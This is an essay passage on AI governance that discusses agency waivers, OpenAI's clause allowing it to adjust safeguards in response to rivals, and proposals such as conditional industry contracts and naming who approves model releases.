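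The number of waivers an agency grants is, by itself, weak evidence of how careful it is. An agency that grants none may be careful, or its staff may have found it easier to classify their systems as low-impact. Most people will choose the convenient classification if it takes an afternoon and an honest waiver request takes six months. This is a reason to keep waivers fairly easy to obtain and impossible to hide.

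### The cost of going first

A company that binds itself while its rivals do not may lose customers, staff and investors to them. A clause in OpenAI's framework addresses this by letting the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause divided safety experts.

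Those conditions make the clause better than a simple right to match competitors. But if two companies had the same clause and each stayed slightly safer than the other's last release, their standards could still fall step by step. Suppose safeguards can be scored from 0 to 100, and a reckless newcomer releases a model at 40. Companies at 90 may then drop to 45 without breaking the rule that they stay safer than the rival, and only their own judgement about overall risk would stop them.

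OpenAI has called for shared thresholds that a developer could pass only after proving its safeguards adequate, so that cautious companies do not suffer commercially. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed, much as a treaty waits for enough countries to ratify it, so that no company has to stop alone. A company that refused to sign could still race, so they expect that the strongest systems will eventually need a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise wrote of developers being "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

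The argument about competition is much weaker against naming who decides. A promise to stop training can set a company back months, but publishing who may approve a release, who may overrule that person and how many waivers they granted last year gives a rival almost nothing it can use. It would cause some embarrassment and perhaps some lawsuits. Anthropic could do this for the pause it announced in November by naming who will decide when releases resume and what evidence that person will need.
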